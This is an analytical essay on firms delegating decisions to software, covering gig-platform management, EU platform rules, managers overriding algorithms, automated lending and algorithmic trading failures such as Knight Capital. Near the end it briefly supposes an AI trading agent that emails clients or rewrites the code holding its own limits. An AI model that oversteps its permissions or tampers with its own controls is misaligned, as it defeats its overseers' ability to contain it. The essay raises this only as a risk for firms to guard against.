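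A bank that refuses a good borrower loses the profit on the loan, which gives it a reason to be careful. Uber would have a similar reason if drivers left for a rival whenever it treated them unfairly, or asked for more pay to make up for that risk. That pressure is weak where plenty of other people are waiting to drive.

Injuries are another possible harm to workers. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that an internal Amazon study had linked the pace of work to injuries and proposed that the company stop disciplining workers for missing speed targets. Amazon didn't adopt the proposal. It said a later internal review had found that the study's analysis was wrong.

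### The case for software as a manager

Supervisors have favourites. A dispatcher can save the airport runs for his friends and give short trips to a driver he has quarrelled with. Software that applies the same rule to everybody removes this favouritism and leaves a record that a court or a union can examine. Three of the four drivers in Amsterdam won the right to learn which factors had counted against them and roughly how much, which they could not have learned from a dispatcher.

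Managers disagree about whether the tools reduce bias. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly believed they did, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are opinions, and a biased manager may not judge bias well. A rule can also be applied consistently and still be unfair, as Deliveroo's was to riders who fell ill.

The evidence on productivity is better. Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared Uber drivers with taxi drivers in five American cities. On average, the share of working time spent with a passenger was about 30% higher for Uber drivers. The researchers attributed this to Uber's matching software, its larger scale, its flexible hours and prices, and inefficient taxi regulations, but the comparison can't separate the effects of each. Still, drivers earn nothing while idle, so if better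 matching fills even part of that time, drivers and passengers can both gain.

Another study suggests that a firm can get much of the benefit while people keep making the decisions about discipline. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. The software reported suspicious patterns to managers, who decided what to do about them. Theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%. These changes came mostly from the same waiters behaving differently, apparently just because they knew they were being watched, rather than from managers replacing them.

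The economic case for software is strong for assigning trips, where speed matters and a poor match does little harm. It is much weaker for permanent dismissals, which are rare enough for people to review and where software is mainly useful for flagging cases for a person to investigate. A firm that considers only its own costs may still automate part of the dismissal process, because it doesn't pay for most of the mistakes.

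### What Europe now requires

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The best-known rule in the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. The directive also regulates the algorithms that platforms use to manage them.

Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss or punish them for using that power. A loan officer has real authority over a loan under similar conditions. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported. They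 can also ask for a review, which the platform must normally answer within two weeks.

The directive therefore treats the five kinds of decision differently. Software can still assign trips and calculate fares, with people available to review the results afterwards. For suspensions, the law rules out contingent delegation and requires something like an approval desk, even when the platform suspects fraud and needs to act quickly. That will cost platforms more than reviewing permanent deactivations would. Because the directive sets no minimum time per case, a platform could have one person approve hundreds of suspensions a day. Courts would then have to decide what "enough staff" means, much as the Amsterdam court had to decide what counted as a review.

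Amazon's warehouses fall outside these rules, because the directive covers only digital labour platforms.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four seem to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli had listed the first three a day before the deadline, and a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), is tagged with all four. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

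The Czech Republic published one in August and expects its main provisions to apply from January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). The European Commission has urged the others to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). It can also take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistleblowers late. Until the national laws take effect, drivers in most of Europe will have to rely on the data protection rules that the four drivers used in Amsterdam.

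## Do managers who overrule algorithms raise or lower profits?

Europe's new rules for platforms protect a reviewer's power to overrule the software. A firm's owners gain by leaving managers some discretion to do this if overrides usually raise profits, and by taking it away if overrides usually lower them.

Suppose a shop's software recommends ordering 100 garden chairs and the buyer orders 150. She might have one of three reasons:

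- She has private information, because the manufacturer told her about a television advert that the software doesn't know about.
- She is looking after her own interests, because her boss complains when the shop runs out of chairs but never notices unsold ones.
- She is mistakenly confident that she can predict a hot summer.

A buyer may order more than the algorithm recommends because of private information, self-interest or false confidence, and the order looks the same in each case. Profits can help identify private information, since only better information should make overrides profitable on average. Self-interest and false confidence are harder to tell apart because both lose money. The owner would have to change the buyer's bonus and see whether the extra orders stop, or show her how her past orders turned out and see whether she learns.

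### Hiring against a test's advice

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem, since the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training. Once a firm began using the test, its new hires stayed just over 25% longer.

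The researchers then compared 445 recruiters who made about 91,000 hires using the test. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter passed over an applicant for someone with a lower rating. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions than colleagues at the same location hired people who left sooner. If a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed 6–7% less time, or about six days less for the median worker.

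Recruiters might have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers, but figures on output per hour, which cover about a quarter of hires, show no sign of this. The green applicants might also have been unusually weak in some months. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at better-rated applicants whom the recruiter first passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. But greens passed over for reds stayed 14% longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed 12% longer.

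So private information can't be the whole explanation. But Hoffman and colleagues can't separate self-interest from mistaken confidence, and their model treats both as a single "bias". The firms also didn't assign discretion at random. The data record hires but not job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored them, although the results held up where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. Hoffman and colleagues also cite research in which managers' judgement was valuable in more skilled work, so their findings may not apply to hiring an engineer.

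### Changing the order or correcting the forecast

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested what happened when merchants at a car-parts retailer could overrule its software. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. The software has less sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant's knowledge of the trade probably helps more there.

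*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the opposite result from a field experiment at a spare-parts chain. Letting merchants change the forecasts that the inventory software used to calculate stock levels raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

The difference may come from what the merchants could change. Suppose a merchant hears that a popular car is reaching the age when its water pumps fail. She now knows something about demand, but she is no better than the software at calculating how many pumps each shop should stock. If she corrects the forecast, the company can use her knowledge and still leave the calculation to the software. But the experiments didn't compare the two approaches directly, so differences in the software or the products could also explain the gap.

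The 2025 experiment also gives the best evidence that managers have private information. The merchants' increases and reductions almost cancelled out, so they weren't just correcting a constant error, as anyone with last year's figures could do if the software always forecast ten sales too few. Random changes would have made the forecasts worse. In a web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele calculate that the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast errors (a measure of how widely the errors scatter) but removed 4,130 by offsetting the software's mistakes. The merchants must have known something about particular products that the software had missed.

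The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the net gain from merchants' changes to the forecasts, while full automation did better for several groups of low-margin products. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of low-margin products and 82% of high-margin ones. If the retailer had barred changes in the groups where automation did better, the total gain would have been about a tenth larger, but the retailer would have had to identify those groups in advance.

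Owners have more reason to distrust managers when they raise an algorithm's demand forecast than when they lower it. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Increases were more likely to make a forecast worse, while reductions usually helped, especially large ones. This could be because managers are optimistic, or because their bosses complain only when stock runs out.

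### Zalando blocks its managers' discounts

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, software sets a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers can override the discount, but only to lower the price, and they apply the same discount in every country. Pricing managers then approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, not whether each price makes sense.

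Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked some of these overrides and let others through. A 15-day pilot covered about 33,000 products and only the half of overrides that the company's forecasts rated worst. The category managers didn't know about it. A 13-day experiment then covered all overrides across about 650,000 products. Blocking overrides had these effects on the products concerned:

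| | Pilot, worst-rated half of overrides | Main experiment, all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | about +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change |

(The 237% is probably so large because these products had been earning close to nothing.)

Good and bad overrides seem to have cancelled each other out in the main experiment. Blocking the half of the overrides predicted to have better results reduced profits, while blocking the rest appeared to raise them, though not by a statistically significant amount.

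A firm can gain from blocking some overrides even if overrides don't change profit on average. Suppose 50 overrides earn €30 each and another 50 lose €30 each. Blocking all 100 gains nothing, but blocking only the 50 that lose money gains €1,500. Zalando could predict which overrides were likely to lose money by comparing the expected profit margins at the manager's price and the software's price. If it acted on those predictions, managers could still propose discounts, but software would decide which overrides took effect.

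Huelden and colleagues think the uniform discounts cause much of the lost profit. A jacket might need 40% off in Spain but sell at full price in Poland. When the researchers blocked overrides, prices varied more between countries. Managers seem to set uniform discounts more from lack of time than from self-interest or overconfidence. The average product category contains about 39,000 products, and nobody could set a price for each one in every country.

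Two weeks may be too short to measure a discount's full effect on profit. A discount that loses money at first might leave Zalando with fewer unsold coats in spring. The experiments also can't show what managers would stop learning if they permanently lost the power to override, which is the loss of effort that Athey and colleagues worry about.

### Consistency, better software and rare disasters

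Managers may also make bad decisions because they are inconsistent. Huelden and colleagues describe an experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), who built software to imitate the past pricing decisions of salespeople at a business-to-business company. Its recommendations raised profits, probably because it applied the salespeople's judgement more consistently than they did. In a study of hotels by Garcia and colleagues (2023), managers who had private information, or thought they did, didn't necessarily set better room prices than the software recommended.

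The value of discretion also depends on what would replace it. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales staff adjust prices locally. The researchers estimated that the company could have earned up to 27% more by centrally setting prices optimised for each market. Its actual list prices were much less fine-grained, which left the staff more room to improve on them. As software gets better, overrides that used to raise profits may no longer do so.

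None of these experiments was designed to measure what people are worth in an emergency. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automated pricing pushed to $23 million, and thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. A two-week trial will usually miss this kind of failure. If such a failure would cost a retailer £100,000 and happens every five years, the ability to stop it is worth up to £20,000 a year, even if everyday overrides lose money. But a retailer can give someone the power to stop the software and still prevent managers from adjusting ordinary prices.

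### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's products to buy, which warehouses to keep them in and what to pay. In 2012 senior executives began asking whether people needed to do this, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million. His team tested new methods by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what staff had done.

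At first the predictions appeared as advice in the vendor managers' ordering tools. In 2015 the project took the name "Hands off the Wheel", and managers were supposed to let the software do the work. Executives set high targets for the share of the software's decisions that people would not override. Pricing, purchasing and inventory planning became partly or fully automated.

At first, Amazon's managers could easily override the software, for example by ordering extra stock when a brand warned them about a marketing campaign. As the software improved, Amazon increasingly discouraged overrides and made managers justify them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). Some overrides also needed a category manager's approval. Software took over some negotiations too. Suppliers used to phone their vendor manager to offer a short promotion called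 a "lightning deal", but later entered the offer in a portal that accepted or rejected it.

Requiring managers to justify overrides should discourage careless ones, but it will also stop some good ones. If a manager expects an override to earn Amazon $500, but would have to spend an hour defending it and wouldn't share in the money, she will probably leave the order alone. Targets for automation make this worse, because a profitable override counts against her team as much as a foolish one.

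The people who describe the software as a success are mostly insiders. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, called it "a better model". These accounts are weaker evidence than Zalando's experiments, but it is hard to imagine a business of Amazon's scale returning to manual buying. Mital's *Anomaly Detection in Automated Buying Systems* puts the inventory ordered by Amazon's systems at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Herbrich said that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles between 10,000 and 100,000, though Amazon says he meant these figures only as an example. A manager with 10,000 products would have about 14 seconds for each in a 40-hour week.

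TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* recounts how Amazon's buyers became more like auditors. When the software failed to forecast sales of basic items such as white socks, Herbrich ordered a review of its inputs, which showed that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, partly because of spelling mistakes. Herbrich described the new job as "changing the inputs" instead of deciding how many units to buy. Merchants at the spare-parts chain also added value by changing the inputs.

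One former vendor manager said that some teams had shrunk from twelve people to three in two years, and that almost everyone he knew in retail had become a product or program manager. Those jobs involve developing new products and projects. Amazon says the programme was meant to free people for new work, not to eliminate jobs.

### Loans with no human involvement

Consumer lending is about as automated as Amazon's buying. The software of Upstart, an American company, assesses loan applications. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of the loans it enabled were fully automated, with no human intervention by the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Upstart (2025) reports 428,056 loans for that quarter, worth about $2.9 billion, so about 390,000 were fully automated.

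The 91% covers only loans that Upstart's customers received, so it doesn't measure how often a person reviewed a refusal. It is also unclear whether staff judged the other 9% or only checked a document. A lender this automated has few overrides to learn from. To find out what loan officers would have caught, it would have to send them a random sample of the loans the software approved.

The average loan was about $6,800. A $50 review would have to reduce expected losses by about 0.7% of the loan to cover its cost. But most of that benefit might go to others, because Upstart's partner banks have been the lenders of record and investors buy many of the loans. Upstart (2025) told analysts that 30 investors took part in one sale of securities backed by its loans. The investment firm Castlelake agreed in late 2025 to buy up to $1.5 billion of loans over 12 months, according to Fintool, a financial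 data site.

These investors bear the losses on the loans they buy, so they are principals too. A buyer that commits money a year ahead does so before the software has chosen most of the borrowers, and its main protection is that it can stop buying later. This gives Upstart a reason to keep losses low, but a weaker and slower one than holding every loan itself would. Upstart has also been looking for outside funding for its newer products, which suggests that it carries some of the risk on them.

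Upstart is now acquiring the formal authority as well. In July 2026 a US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, conditionally approved its plan for a bank, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Receives Conditional OCC Approval for Bank Charter* (2026). Pape's *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (2026) explains that the bank will displace partner banks as the primary originator, while loan buyers keep their role. The company that owns the software will then also be the formal lender, but investors will still carry much of the credit risk. Upstart's loan originations jumped 50%, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026).

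### Why managers may resist

Even when automation would raise profits, the managers who have to introduce it may lose out. Suppose a retailer could cut a team of twelve buyers to three, and each buyer costs $150,000 a year. The owners would save $1.35 million a year. The head of the team would keep her job but manage only three people, so she might lose some pay and her next promotion. The owners could easily afford to compensate her. But first they need to know whether the software is good enough, and they would naturally ask her, even though she may have a reason to say it isn't.

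A manager can accept the software and then overrule it, without opposing it openly. In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, all the locations had formally adopted a hiring test. The test increased the time workers stayed by about 26% at locations where recruiters overruled it at an average rate, but by only about 9% where that rate was one standard deviation higher. The recruiters may have sincerely trusted their own judgement, but the effect on the owners was the same as if they had resisted the test deliberately.

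A manager who wants to keep her discretion can also point to some overrides that made money. Owners who hear only about those will overestimate the value of her discretion. They could measure its true value by blocking a random sample of overrides, as Zalando did, but managers have little reason to suggest it.

Amazon's buyers seem to have resisted less than this would predict. They were glad to lose tedious work like managing spreadsheets, and Kantrowitz notes that part of their pay came in Amazon shares. The company also had other jobs for them. When one employee said at a meeting that they were working themselves out of a job, the room laughed. Amazon later laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, most of them middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Those cuts may have had nothing to do with automated buying, but managers who lived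 through them have more reason to protect their jobs.

Firms will therefore probably hand authority over everyday decisions to software in jumps, when senior executives impose a target, rather than steadily as the software improves. This should happen fastest in growing firms that can give the displaced managers other work, and slowest where those managers decide whether the software is ready. Executives give up little of their own authority when they automate a buyer's orders, so they will probably be much slower to automate their own decisions.

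## What does automated trading show about delegation under limits?

Amazon's executives had to push its buyers into leaving the software alone. Trading firms needed less persuading, and they have the longest record of letting software commit large sums with nobody approving each decision. In 2011 and 2012 a single program at Knight Capital, an American broker, carried out about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) now describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. (ESMA is the EU's financial markets regulator.)

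A good price may last less than a second, so a trader who had to approve every order would miss many good prices. Firms instead give the software a mandate with set limits and let it trade within them without approval for each order.

### What goes into a trading mandate

Suppose a fund has £100 million and uses software to trade the shares of 600 large European companies. Its mandate might have these layers:

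| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Investment objective | Beat the European market over three years |
| Permitted instruments | The 600 shares, with no options and no borrowing |
| Position and loss limits | At most £2 million in any company; no new trades that day after a loss of £1.5 million |
| Order checks | Reject any order above £100,000, or priced more than 3% away from the last trade |
| Kill switch | Cancel all unfilled orders at once |

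The layers catch different mistakes. If a bug makes the program buy the same share repeatedly in orders of £100,000, every order passes the order check, and 1,000 of them would spend the whole fund. But the position limit stops the program after 20 orders. If the share then falls by 30%, the fund loses £600,000, or 0.6% of its money.

Loss limits are less exact. The program stops trading after losing £1.5 million, but the fund still owns its shares and can keep losing money on them until somebody sells them. A kill switch has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have one, but the switch only has to cancel unfilled orders and doesn't undo completed trades.

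People choose the objective, the instruments, the limits and which program to run, and they decide when to restart it after a stop. The software chooses what to buy, when, and at what price. This gives the fund's managers firmer control than a bank executive has over a credit model. A £2 million limit holds even if the program is wrong about every share, whereas a cut-off score controls the bank's risk only if the model's scores are roughly right.

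Some trading software decides what to buy, and some only carries out a purchase or sale that a person has already decided on. Both the market crash of May 2010 and Knight's losses in 2012 began with software of the second kind, even though its job sounds much safer.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, with markets already falling over the Greek debt crisis, an American mutual fund company decided to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated what happened next, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their staff's report.

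The company could have traded by hand or used a broker, but it chose a program instructed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. For a sale of this size within the previous year, it had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then and 20 minutes this time.

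A volume target makes sense when heavy trading means plenty of buyers, which is usually true but wasn't that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in huge quantities but hold very little at any time, bought many of the first contracts and were soon trading them back and forth with each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program counted all these trades as volume. Suppose volume is normally 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If traders passing the same contracts around raise volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived.

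The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied and soon began to recover. The program kept selling for about five more minutes as prices rose.

The program followed its mandate exactly, and the fault lay in what people had left out of the mandate. A minimum duration of five hours or an instruction to wait after a sharp fall in price would have slowed the sale. But the program wasn't the only seller. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, while investors selling for longer-term reasons sold more than 80,000 between them.

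The pause in the E-Mini didn't stabilize individual shares. The sudden fall triggered automatic pauses in the programs of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. People at these firms then had to decide whether to resume trading. They couldn't tell whether the prices were real or there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could cover only some securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels.

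Each of those pauses protected the firm that set it, but together they removed the buyers everyone else relied on. Because a firm can set sensible limits for itself and still add to a crash, regulators later introduced pauses that halt trading in an individual share across the whole market.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's SMARS program split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed.

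The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened on 1 August, that setting started the old function on the eighth server, which kept trading after parent orders were full.

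In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring tool also didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that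 were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

Knight's staff had formal authority for all 45 minutes, since they could have disconnected SMARS from the market. But they didn't know what was wrong and had no instructions on when to disconnect it, and their one major intervention made things worse.

An automatic stop would have worked without anyone diagnosing the fault. The unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped SMARS in about a second. If the losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

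The SEC found that Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market. Knight had no control that compared orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. It also lacked adequate procedures for installing code and responding to emergencies. In its reviews, Knight had never considered that SMARS might malfunction. The chief executive's annual certificate was also defective, because the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

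The penalty was tiny compared with the loss, which Knight already had strong reason to avoid. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. One of its trading groups already had programs that shut down automatically when they lost too much, so the firm knew how to build such a control. Evidently, a firm that bears the full cost of a mistake may still not pay to prevent it, at least when the mistake is rare and nobody has imagined it.

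### Rules that stop software without approving its orders

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the crash. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is out of range, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so customers can't loosen them. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. A broker can meet these requirements without having a person approve individual orders.

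The EU's regulation, which the European Commission adopted in July 2016, is more specific about what people must do:

- Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it or substantially updates it.
- If a strategy repeats itself more than a preset number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
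- Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that reach them within five seconds.
- A blocked order can go through only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

So humans approve program launches, restarts and exceptions, which are rare enough to study properly. A firm that launches two programs a month can spend a week testing each, but a person reviewing the 4 million trades Knight made in 45 minutes, at one second per trade, would need more than four months of eight-hour days, weekends included.

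Firms don't always apply these controls well. After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' checks on orders before they reach the market. Most firms had such checks, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust. ESMA therefore set out its expectations in a non-binding briefing. A firm must have "hard blocks" that a trader can't override alone or avoid by splitting a large order into small ones. It may add "soft blocks", which warn a trader but let them go ahead. To catch a program stuck in a loop, the firm should also compare the total of the child orders with the parent order, a check that would have caught Knight's error.

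Europe's trading rules stop people from overruling certain software, whereas its rules for delivery and ride-hailing platforms protect people's power to overrule software. There is a good reason for the difference. A reviewer at Uber may know something about a driver that the fraud software missed. A trader who wants to exceed a limit may also know something the software missed, but he may be trying to win back a loss with the firm's money, and he is likely to sound equally sure of himself in either case.

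ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if software chose the price, timing or quantity, even if a trader has to authorise the orders. A trading firm therefore can't escape the controls by adding nominal human approval, whereas Uber would have had less to explain to its drivers if it had had a convincing human sign-off.

### Do funds run by software earn more?

If software invested much better than people, funds that kept human stock-pickers would struggle to survive. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic funds, in which a computer follows rules with little or no daily human intervention, with discretionary funds, in which people make the day-to-day decisions. It used a database of more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014.

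The researchers looked at macro funds, which bet on things like currencies and interest rates, and at equity funds, which bet on shares. They subtracted the returns that an investor could have earned from well-known sources, such as simply holding shares and bonds. The returns are annual and after fees, and the last column divides them by volatility, a measure of how much they fluctuate:

| | Adjusted return | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
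|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic funds have slightly higher ratios in the last column, but over 18 and a half years luck would typically move each ratio by about 0.23 in either direction. Harvey and colleagues describe the performance as similar after adjusting for volatility, and conclude that investors' distrust of systematic funds isn't justified. At the end of 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds but managed only 26% of the money.

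The researchers had ties to Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so a finding that systematic funds deserve more trust suits their employer. Their method was also rough, because they counted a fund as systematic if its description contained any of six words or parts of words, such as "computer", "model" or "system". They would have counted a stock-picker who mentioned his valuation model as systematic, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

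Still, the result is evidence against the idea that competition soon eliminates firms that keep people in charge. Trading is one of the most competitive businesses, its software was already good, and after 18 years more than two thirds of hedge funds remained discretionary.

"Systematic" trading includes much besides machine learning, such as following rules written decades ago, and these data end before today's AI. Funds that rely mainly on machine learning have a much shorter record. The most striking recent figures come from China, where quant funds, which trade by computer model and increasingly use AI, beat human managers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, according to *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026). Ningbo Lingjun, which had tightened its risk controls and begun monitoring its trading in real time, led the top quant funds with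 an average return of more than 70%.

One very good year is weak evidence of skill, since 18 years weren't enough elsewhere to show whether people or software did better. The Chinese comparison also doesn't distinguish machine learning from older methods, and the funds may have taken more risk. But investors didn't wait for better evidence. The money in Chinese quant funds more than doubled in less than a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, about a third of the country's hedge fund industry. Shanghai Minority Asset Management, which used to rely on human judgement to pick stocks, has moved to AI agents that it trained to spot cognitive biases. Competition for investors' money can evidently push a firm to delegate before anyone knows whether the software is better in the long run.

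### AI agents at the trading desk

Investment professionals have mostly presented AI agents as assistants. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes agents that support human managers by analysing investments, risks and portfolio choices at scale.

Brian Kelly closed his hedge fund and built a new one in which AI agents replace the researchers, technical analysts, risk staff and operations staff, according to *关掉“古法研究型”基金，他用Agent重做一家“AI对冲基金”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. One agent argues against every investment judgement. The team used to cost several million dollars a year, and the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000.

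A saving like that could matter more than any improvement in judgement. Suppose a fund manages $100 million and its team costs $3 million a year. Replacing the team with agents that cost $40,000 a year would save almost 3% of the fund's assets annually, while the average discretionary equity fund in Harvey and colleagues' data had an adjusted return of 1.2%. The fund could therefore be better off even if the agents were somewhat worse than the people they replaced. Replacing the risk staff is the riskiest way to save, because if the agent that proposes a trade and the agent that checks it run on the same model, they may well overlook the same problem.

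Private investors are delegating too. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI to write their own trading programs and are handing their portfolios to AI agents. These investors have no risk department. Their broker's checks should still stop an order they can't pay for, but those checks exist to protect the broker and the market, and they will let through a foolish investment that is within the size limits.

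Regulators have so far fitted AI into existing rules. In March 2025 the SEC held a roundtable on AI in finance that, according to A-Team Insight, "wasn't about rulemaking". ESMA notes that neither the EU's main law on financial markets nor its detailed standards for algorithmic trading specifically address AI. It wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and it warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change. According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA also expects firms designing order checks to consider whether a trading signal comes from technology that can give different answers to the same question, such as generative AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently count algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but the list is reviewed every year.

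The order checks should carry over well to AI agents. A £100,000 limit works the same way whether a simple formula or a language model produced the order, and the firm doesn't have to understand the model's reasoning to enforce it. Testing carries over less well, because an agent given the same inputs twice may behave differently. An agent with other tools can also do harm without placing an order, for instance by emailing a client or rewriting the code that holds its limits. The firm would have to keep those limits somewhere the agent can't reach.

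Existing rules on responsibility may also become harder to apply. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, under a rule listed in its *Market Access Rule*. If an AI agent writes the strategy, the obvious person to register is whoever asked for it, but that person may not understand the strategy well enough to answer for it.

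### What other business decisions lack

A trading firm can see what its positions are worth at any moment, whereas a bank may wait two years to find out that a loan was bad, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. But a trading firm learns about its losses much faster than about its skill. A fund with a true ratio of 0.45, the best in the table, would need about 20 years of results before its investors could be fairly confident that it hadn't just been lucky. Trading firms can still delegate because their limits depend on positions and losses, which they can measure immediately.

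Trades are also fairly cheap to reverse. Knight's $460 million loss was only about 7% of the value of the positions it had built up by mistake, because other traders were willing to take them at some price. A company that wrongly dismisses a worker has no market where it can quickly offload the mistake.

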